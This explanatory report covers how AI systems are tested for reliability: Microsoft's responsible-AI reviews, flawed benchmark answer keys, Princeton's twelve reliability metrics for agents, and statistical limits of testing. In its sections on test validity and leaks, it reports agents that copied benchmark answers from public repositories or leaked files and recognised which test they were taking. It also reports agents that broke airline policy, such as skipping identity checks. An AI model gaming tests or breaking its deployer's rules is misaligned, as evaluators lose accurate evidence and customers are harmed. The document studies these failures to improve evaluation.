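The current Standard has a different structure. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), published in September, the company added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on topics such as memory and autonomous agents in 2024 and 2025, then reworked the whole Standard over the past year. One chapter now covers developing AI and another covers deploying other companies' applications. The requirements for developers differ between models, platforms on which customers build, and finished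 applications. Core requirements always apply, while others apply only in certain scenarios, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations.

Microsoft is moving away from evaluations of individual models and one-off assessments because it considers them less effective when an agent combines several models, tools and data sources. Problems may then come from the combination, so Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) emphasises monitoring and intervention as well as assessment before deployment. The company reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. To judge how strict these reviews were, a reader would also need to know how many products failed and what happened to them.

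### What makes the evidence valid

A test is valid if passing it is good evidence that the system will stay within its limits in its intended use. The test data must therefore resemble the data the system will receive in that use. In 2022, Microsoft required teams to define their data needs by intended use, the people affected and the geographic areas of deployment. A sample that matches ordinary use may still contain too few rare cases to measure their error rate. The airline might therefore collect extra handwritten certificates, report their error rate separately, and weight them at their normal share when calculating the overall rate.

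Developers must also keep the test data separate from the training data, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without learning anything that works on new ones. Removing exact copies may not be enough. If 50 certificates from one hospital share a layout and the same doctor's handwriting, putting 40 in training and 10 in the test would make the software look better than it is at reading certificates from new hospitals.

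Keeping test answers away from agents is harder, because agents can look things up during the test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which web-browsing agents found the answers to a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in a public repository and copied them. In other cases, coding agents found later versions of the program they were supposed to repair that already contained the repair. These successes don't show that the agents could do the work if the answers did not already exist.

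A benchmark's answer key has to be right as well. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes bookings in a database. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their study of reliability, citing Cuadron and colleagues (2025), who found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions.

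Kirgis and colleagues checked the same 50 tasks before learning of the earlier result. They found problems in 25, of which 20 were also on the earlier list. In nine tasks, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. An agent could fail these tasks by following the policy. Eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading.

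Removing the 25 flawed tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both figures amount to about ten tasks, first out of 50 and then out of 25, so the agents had almost never completed a flawed task in all five attempts. The errors also distorted measures other than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence may look overconfident because its correct answer is marked wrong.

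These audits probably missed errors that favoured the agents. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and their automated check considered only failed runs, so they could easily have missed an answer key that accepted wrong answers. *Veritas* (2026), a study of the automatic checkers that grade agents, found such keys in τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. In 24 airline tasks (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), the reference solution makes no change to the database, for instance because the right response may be to refuse a request, so the checker cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing.

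Better answer keys take a lot of human work. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle emotional customers, replayed its reference solutions to confirm that they worked, then reviewed all 580 test tasks by hand and corrected 101 before including them. A person also completed selected tasks that every model had failed, to show that they were solvable. Evidence from Kirgis and colleagues suggests that language models can help with such reviews but can't yet replace them. Two models flagged 35 and 33 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, while people confirmed only 25. The two human teams disagreed about nine tasks, which suggests that some "correct" answers are a matter of judgement.

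Finally, a test with a perfect answer key may still measure the wrong thing. On the corrected airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar success rates over repeated attempts, but Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo about four times as likely to break the airline's policy when a customer pressed for an exception. Customers do press for exceptions, so an airline that compared the two models only by success rate would have missed a large difference. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a study of coding agents by the research organisation METR, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automated tests, often for poor code quality.

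### Models without a fixed intended use

The 2022 Standard required teams to set acceptable error rates for a system's intended uses. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or coding assistant, may have thousands of uses, most of which its provider did not plan. The provider can't know whether a customer will use the model to draft speeches or read death certificates, so it can't choose the operating factors or error limits.

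This conflicts with normal practice in safety engineering. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of automated functions must show that a function is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context. Khlaaf argues that without a defined operating range, general-purpose models have too many risks to evaluate. Aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and there is no certificate for a "generic" vehicle. An assessor cannot make up for a missing operating range by studying how a model was built, because the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns.

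#### Evaluation for each use

Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, even if some risks recur. Assessors choose an application, then identify the people involved, the parts of the system where harm could begin, the groups at particular risk and the assets at stake. In one example, a skin cancer detection model may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data under-represent patients with that skin. The method works well for identifying such hazards but less well for deciding whether they are tolerable, because Khlaaf leaves estimating their likelihood to future work.

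Several sources from 2026 also give a central role to deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. Kirgis and colleagues say that deployers know best which failures matter and how many they can tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot to live use, and raise the requirements as the agent becomes more autonomous. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

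Microsoft now follows a similar procedure when it deploys other companies' applications. Its staff assess the provider's documentation, review the risks of the particular deployment, inform users, and monitor performance after launch. These rules do not bind Microsoft's customers, many of whom have far fewer people to do the work. A small airline could collect its own certificates and measure error rates on them, but it could not easily find out whether similar documents were in the model's training data or whether the provider had changed the model since the test. Providers therefore still have to supply evidence, even if they cannot make the final judgment.

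#### Limits on capabilities

Another approach is to control what a model or product can do, whatever its use. Microsoft tracks model capabilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, under a policy it first published in February 2025. It updated the policy in 2026 to clarify how it tracks harmful manipulation and the loss of human control. A provider can test for these dangers before release because they do not depend on how a customer intends to use the model. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) also describes reviews of every flagship model added to the service through which it offers OpenAI's models. A model that passes every test for dangerous capabilities could still be unreliable at ordinary tasks, for example by misreading one death certificate in five.

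Limits on what an application can do are more relevant to everyday reliability. Microsoft gives the example of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars. It has only the permissions its user has, and needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything. However, users can give that approval in their first instructions. A user who tells the agent to "sort out my calendar and email everyone affected" may have approved a message they would have stopped if they had read it. These limits reduce the harm the agent can do, but they don't measure how often it gets the task right.

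#### Usage policies

Providers can also state which uses they support and which they forbid. This gives deployers notice, and the 2022 Standard already required Microsoft to tell customers about unsupported uses. But a written rule does not change how a model behaves, and people may ignore it or never see it. Copilot Cowork goes further by refusing requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. A built-in refusal is easier to test than a contract clause because engineers can try many versions of the forbidden request and count how many succeed.

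A policy that rules out a use is unconvincing when people already use the system that way. Microsoft reports that people ask more than 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products, including its search engine. A notice saying that a chatbot is not for medical use would do little to stop them. Microsoft instead developed Copilot Health, a separate space for these questions, in effect giving one common use of a general-purpose assistant its own purpose, population and tests. More than 250 clinicians took part in the evaluation. One risk they considered was that people leave out important details, such as a long flight before calf pain began, so the system asks follow-up questions. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States, matching the group in its earlier user research.

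Only evaluation for a particular use can produce the kind of error rate the airline needs. Capability limits and usage policies are worth having for the many uses nobody has evaluated, because they can rule out some serious harms in advance. But they do not make a model technically sound for reading certificates, and a provider that has tested only for dangerous capabilities should not call the model reliable for that task.

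## How dependable behaviour is measured

Two systems can have the same average error rate even though people can depend on one far more than the other. Suppose an airline tries two refund agents, and each completes 60% of its tasks. Agent A succeeds on the same 60% every time and fails on the rest. Agent B has a 60% chance of success on every task, each time it tries. Staff can work around agent A's failures because they are predictable, but they can't work around agent B's.

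| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks with at least one success in five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks with five successes in five runs | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Agent B's chance of five successes in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and its chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the best result would prefer agent B, while an airline that needs the right answer every time would prefer agent A.

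Outcome consistency quantifies the difference between agents A and B. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. For agent A, p is always 1 or 0, so every task scores 1. For agent B, p is 0.6 in the long run, so each task scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04.

Average accuracy also does not measure how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each succeed 80% of the time. One fails by putting files in the wrong folder, and the other by permanently deleting shared documents.

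### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked for measures of reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control. They found four concerns that recur under different names: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability means that an agent's confidence indicates whether it will succeed.

Classical engineering treats reliability as a probability. To calculate it, engineers need an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of demands and limits on the operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents currently have none of these, so they offer working measures instead of a new definition. They leave out availability and maintainability, which depend more on the servers and software around an agent than on its behaviour. The airline's certificate reader comes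 closer to meeting the classical requirements, because it has one task and a written operating range.

Each of the twelve metrics runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How to calculate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
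| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − (edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's ÷ length of the longer sequence), averaged over pairs of runs |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data and tool formats change |
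| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio when instructions are in different words |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for a success or 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule |
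| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity weight of the runs in which it does |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, while predictability is just the Brier metric. Outcome consistency therefore makes up a ninth of the overall score and the Brier metric a third. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, objected that equal weights suit few real uses. A bank would care far more about broken rules than about fluctuating computing costs. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may need other weights and advise them to look at the individual metrics.

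The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model was given the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no faulty answer keys, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. GAIA questions require steps such as browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet or running code. People answer over 90% of the questions correctly.

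The researchers ran each agent on every task five times. Where possible, they set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Results still varied, partly because servers group requests differently and small rounding differences can change a model's output. Since agents in real use often need a higher temperature to do their best work, the study may overstate their reliability.

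To make conditions harder, the researchers then had the model GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user who makes typos and abbreviates. They also simulated faults such as timeouts in 20% of tool calls, and changed the format of dates, field names and tool responses. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also used GPT-4o to check the record of each run for broken rules and rate how serious the errors were.

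Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results. These scores on the 26 airline tasks come from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Provider* (the page for Google).

| Metric | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
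|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mix of actions | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Order of actions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Resources | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Faults | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Prompts | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
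| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Brier | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Harm severity | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

### Consistency

Claude 3 Haiku completed 20.5% of its runs and GPT-5.5 completed 79.5%, but their outcome consistency is similar. Haiku is consistent mainly because it keeps failing the same tasks, so a high consistency score means little without the accuracy.

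An agent's accuracy also sets a minimum for its score. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with 80% accuracy must score at least (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, while one with 50% accuracy can score zero. Agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail therefore get a high score more easily than those in between.

A small number of runs also makes agents look steadier than they are. Agent B's long-run score is 0.04, but five runs will sometimes include four or five successes by luck, so its measured score would average 0.23 with five runs and 0.36 with three. The tracker's airline figures for GPT-5.5 seem to come from three runs on each of the 26 tasks, not the five in the protocol. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, and no number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. If so, GPT-5.5 had the same result every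 time on 21 tasks and GPT-5.2 on 20, and the improvement from 0.79 to 0.83 would come from a single task.

Agents are less consistent on open-ended work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks but only 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that an airline agent has a limited set of tools and permitted changes, whereas an agent on the open web can pursue the same question in many ways. However, the benchmarks also differ in difficulty.

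The agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in different orders. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.61 for consistency in their order. A coding agent might edit the login form before writing tests on one run and do the reverse on the next. Both orders may work, but anyone who has to review the changes or undo half of them will find the second run unfamiliar.

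Resource use also varies. Gemini 3.5 Flash's resource score of 0.69 on GAIA means that cost, time and the other resources measured typically varied by about 37% of their average. Larger models were not always more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a more capable model has more ways to do a task.

#### The corrected formula

The first version of the study used a different formula for outcome consistency, which Princeton's *Methodology* page still shows. It divided the variance of each task's results by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the task, and subtracted the ratio from 1. It used the sample variance, which for five runs equals 1.25 × p(1 − p). Any task with mixed results therefore scored −0.25, which the software rounded up to zero. As a result, the metric only counted the tasks on which all runs agreed, and an agent that succeeded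 four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times.

Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The new formula divides the variance of the observed runs, p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeed, by its maximum, 0.25, and subtracts the result from 1. This gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)², so four successes in five now score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Princeton attributes the mistake to the choice of variance, but the denominator also had to change. If only the variance had changed, the ratio would have been exactly 1, and every task with both successes and failures would still have scored zero.

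The correction can only raise scores. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA now lists a range of 0.58 to 0.84. Some of the increase may come from newer models and repairs to the test software, but it would be wrong to treat all of it as progress.

### Robustness

If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when tools fail, its robustness to faults is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9. Most agents scored close to 1 for faults and format changes. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that these agents handle technical failures well.

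The fault test was mild, however. In the published code, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so all three retries fail only about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Since faults begin in 20% of calls, a fault reaches the agent in about 2% of calls. An agent could score well without being able to recover from a long outage. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.78 on the airline tasks, and one agent kept just 62% of its normal accuracy on GAIA.

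Rewording the instructions separated the models more clearly. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Google's models improved from 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.88 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Rewording lowered performance less on the airline tasks. An agent that slightly misreads a refund request still has only a few actions to choose from, but on the web it may start the wrong search and base every later step on the result.

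Some of the effect may come from the rewordings themselves. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the full meaning, but one of its rewordings names Paris, which makes the question easier, and asks only for "recent" census data, which makes it less exact.

The ratio also favours weak agents, because they have little accuracy to lose. Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.00 for both faults and prompts on the airline tasks, with an accuracy of only 20.5%.

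### Predictability

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and completes 45 of them, then reports 50% confidence on 40 tasks and completes 20. The calibration error is the gap between average confidence and success rate within each confidence group, averaged across groups and weighted by each group's share of the tasks. The first group has a gap of 15 points and the second has none, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09, and the calibration score is 1 − 0.09, or 0.91.

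Discrimination is measured by comparing the confidence of every success with that of every failure. The success has the higher confidence in 900 of the 2,275 pairs, and the two are equal in 1,075. Counting ties as half gives a score of 0.63, whereas random confidence would score 0.5. The Brier metric penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. The average squared gap between confidence and result is 0.226 here, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.77.

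An airline that wants to send its AI agent's doubtful cases to staff needs an agent with good discrimination, meaning that its confidence is generally higher on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help staff decide which tasks to check.

Calibration on the airline tasks has improved from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Such gains don't always mean that agents are better at judging when they are right. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would have calibration and Brier scores equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes very close to this, with an accuracy of 80.8%, a calibration score of 0.81 and a Brier score of 0.82. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an accuracy of 59.0% and scored 0.60 on both measures. Calibration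 improved between the two almost entirely because the newer model was right more often, and discrimination stayed near 0.5.

GPT-5.5 made a more useful advance. Its calibration score is well above its accuracy, and its discrimination score is 0.72, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5.2. The best calibration score on GAIA, 0.97, came from an agent that was right only 68.5% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.5 as well calibrated on that benchmark but find its successor, Opus 4.7, consistently underconfident. Discrimination on GAIA has not generally improved, and for Google's two Flash models it fell from 0.77 to 0.57.

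The PREreview reviewer objected to using agents' own reports of confidence, because the wording of the question can change the answer. Researchers can instead look at the probabilities inside a model or train a separate predictor of failure. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most customers of commercial models can't see those probabilities or take on the extra work. Their results therefore describe what a typical customer can get by asking, which may be less than the models could provide.

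### Safety

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. The severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs with an average weight of 0.7, so its score was 1 − 0.64 × 0.7, or 0.55. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6% of runs with an average weight of 0.6, which gives 0.96. This is among the largest gains in the study, and GPT-5.2 had already reached 0.97.

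Counting the rules an agent breaks can reveal a danger before anyone is harmed. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that skips the identity check because the caller has already given a booking reference. No harm results if the caller is the passenger, but a stranger who guessed the reference could gain access the same way.

The remaining violations are not all trivial. GPT-5.5's compliance score matches five violations in 78 runs. Their average weight is above 0.5, the maximum for a violation below high severity, so at least one was of high severity. The most common type of violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. The combined score can hide such cases, so buyers should look at frequency and severity separately. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that commits high-severity violations in 1% of runs.

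GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made these judgments, and the PREreview reviewer noted that its reliability as a judge is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to have people check the results. GAIA adds little information about safety, since nearly every agent, including the weakest, scores about 1.00.

### Leaks in the test

Before the final version, Princeton found three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers. The file with each question also contained the answer, and the agent, though given only the question, had access to the folder that held the file. Some file paths included the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell which test it was taking. Finally, many agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) had already reported agents searching for a benchmark online instead of solving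 the task.

The Princeton group removed the answers from the files, removed the benchmark's name from the paths, and blocked the common websites. Blocking is the weakest of these fixes because many GAIA tasks need web access and someone can always post another copy.

Leaks can distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. An agent that finds the answer key will give the same correct answer every time and can reasonably be very confident, so it will look consistent and well calibrated. The audit also found faults that lowered scores, such as a missing software component that made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Because the repairs could raise or lower scores, GAIA results from before and after them are hard to compare.

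### Whether capability brings reliability

According to Rabanser and colleagues, the argument that developers need only keep making models more capable is irrelevant to current agents. They accept that it holds for a perfect agent, which would always succeed and so would be perfectly consistent and could safely report full confidence. In their blog post, they estimate that an agent acting alone in high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. For an airline with 10,000 claims a year, that means between ten failures a year and one every ten years.

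The researchers chose their metrics before running the experiments, so their main finding, that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, did not influence the choice. However, a percentage is difficult to compare with a composite score. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose by 59 points and overall reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.89. Haiku already scored 0.98 on robustness, so that part of the score could hardly rise. About five sixths of the gain in reliability came from the Brier metric, which tends to rise with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at recognising its own limits.

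The separate metrics are better evidence that capability and reliability can diverge. Gemini 3.5 Flash is more accurate than GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks but much worse at recognising its own failures. On GAIA, Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable overall.

In the blog post, Rabanser and colleagues also consider how the conclusion could be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They doubt this because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. This is a plausible guess based on other kinds of engineering, but two years of data cannot confirm it.

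The newest model on the tracker dates from May 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. Other tests of newer models measure success, not consistency, but they indicate how close agents are to succeeding so often that consistency would stop mattering. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* sets agents 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. Even much better models would still fail often enough on such work for the pattern of their failures to matter.

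Newer models don't always improve on a given task. Toloka's *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on 711 tasks, each run five times, in which an agent had to follow a policy and leave a database in exactly the right state. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, scored 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. GPT-5.5 had scored 3 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but with more than 21,000 runs, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A company that switched to GPT-5.6 because of its general capability scores could have ended up with a worse agent for this work.

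Rabanser and colleagues also argue that accuracy will stay far from perfect because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. This is less convincing, because a refund request does not become harder when someone publishes a more difficult test. Agents may come to do some routine jobs almost perfectly while still failing on the latest benchmark, and the objection could then be right for those jobs. An organisation would still need to measure success on its own tasks, under its own conditions, to know that it had reached that point.

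### When consistency is unwanted

People want a writing assistant to vary the stories it produces. Developers may also want variety during training, when a model has to try new approaches to discover better ones. Rabanser and colleagues agree that more consistency is not always better, and advise users to give a metric less weight or leave it out if it conflicts with their purpose.

The formula for outcome consistency records only whether each run succeeds, not whether the outputs match. A brainstorming tool that gave ten different useful lists in ten runs would score 1, if each list counted as a success. The objection that a tool with the same ideas every time would score high therefore has less force against this measure than the paper allows. A more serious problem is that an agent that refused the same valid refund for a different wrong reason each day would also score 1. Staff could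 predict the refusal, but they could not prepare a single correction for it.

Varying the steps an agent takes is more of a trade-off. An agent that can try another route may get past an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed plan, but a fixed plan is easier to audit. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues suggest letting agents explore different strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan in use, though they call this idea speculative. It would suit an airline's refund procedure better than research on the open web, where a plan may fail because a page has changed.

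## How much testing supports a reliability claim

An agent that completed all 26 airline tasks in Princeton's study might still fail on as many as 11% of similar tasks. A short test without failures is weak evidence of reliability, because an unreliable system can pass it by luck. How long the test needs to be depends on the failure rate that someone wants to rule out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its tasks, and that the tasks are independent, so that failing one does not change the chance of failing another. The chance of getting through n tasks without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect test, set this chance to 5%:

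(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than the bound, fewer than 5% of tests of this length would be free of failures. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

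Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues want agents acting alone in high-stakes work to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate, which would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure to show. The rule also works for hours of operation, so showing that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

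One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate noticeably. If the failure rate is p, the chance of at most one failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 4.74/n. After one failure in 30,000 trials, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300.

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
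|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 105,100 |

The tester has to choose a row before testing starts. A tester who plans 30,000 trials but extends the test to 47,400 if one failure occurs would pass a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

Good systems often fail such tests too. A system that fails once in 30,000 tasks fails at a third of the allowed rate, yet it has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. A system would need a failure rate of about 1 in 285,000 to have a 90% chance of completing those trials with no failures.

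### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone cannot establish the reliability of the most critical software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years, and these systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

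Engineers can try to shorten the wait by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight computer's target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults alone would take 340,000 years.

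Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide, but programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it. An airline that asked three language models to vote on each death certificate should expect the same problem, since a smudged date is hard for all of them.

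Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no earlier evidence, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000.

Very reliable software may be possible. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, but that record came from many copies in daily use. Extreme targets can also be meaningful. The usual target for airliners, one catastrophic failure per billion hours, gives about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. However, that target excluded software faults, so flight software never had to meet it in a test. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*,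 IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate such rates.

Most AI systems have easier targets than a flight computer, and many can work through test cases much faster than they receive real ones. The airline's software could read 30,000 certificates in just over eight hours if each took one second. But as Butler and Finelli point out, a tester must also determine whether each answer is right. If a staff member took two minutes per certificate, the checking would take 1,000 hours.

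### The evidence from driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

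Demonstrating a modest improvement takes much longer. If the cars were 20% safer, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

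At the time, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. The project became the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is nearly RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Waymo's main results count deaths together with serious injuries.

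The results for injuries are much stronger. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
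| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
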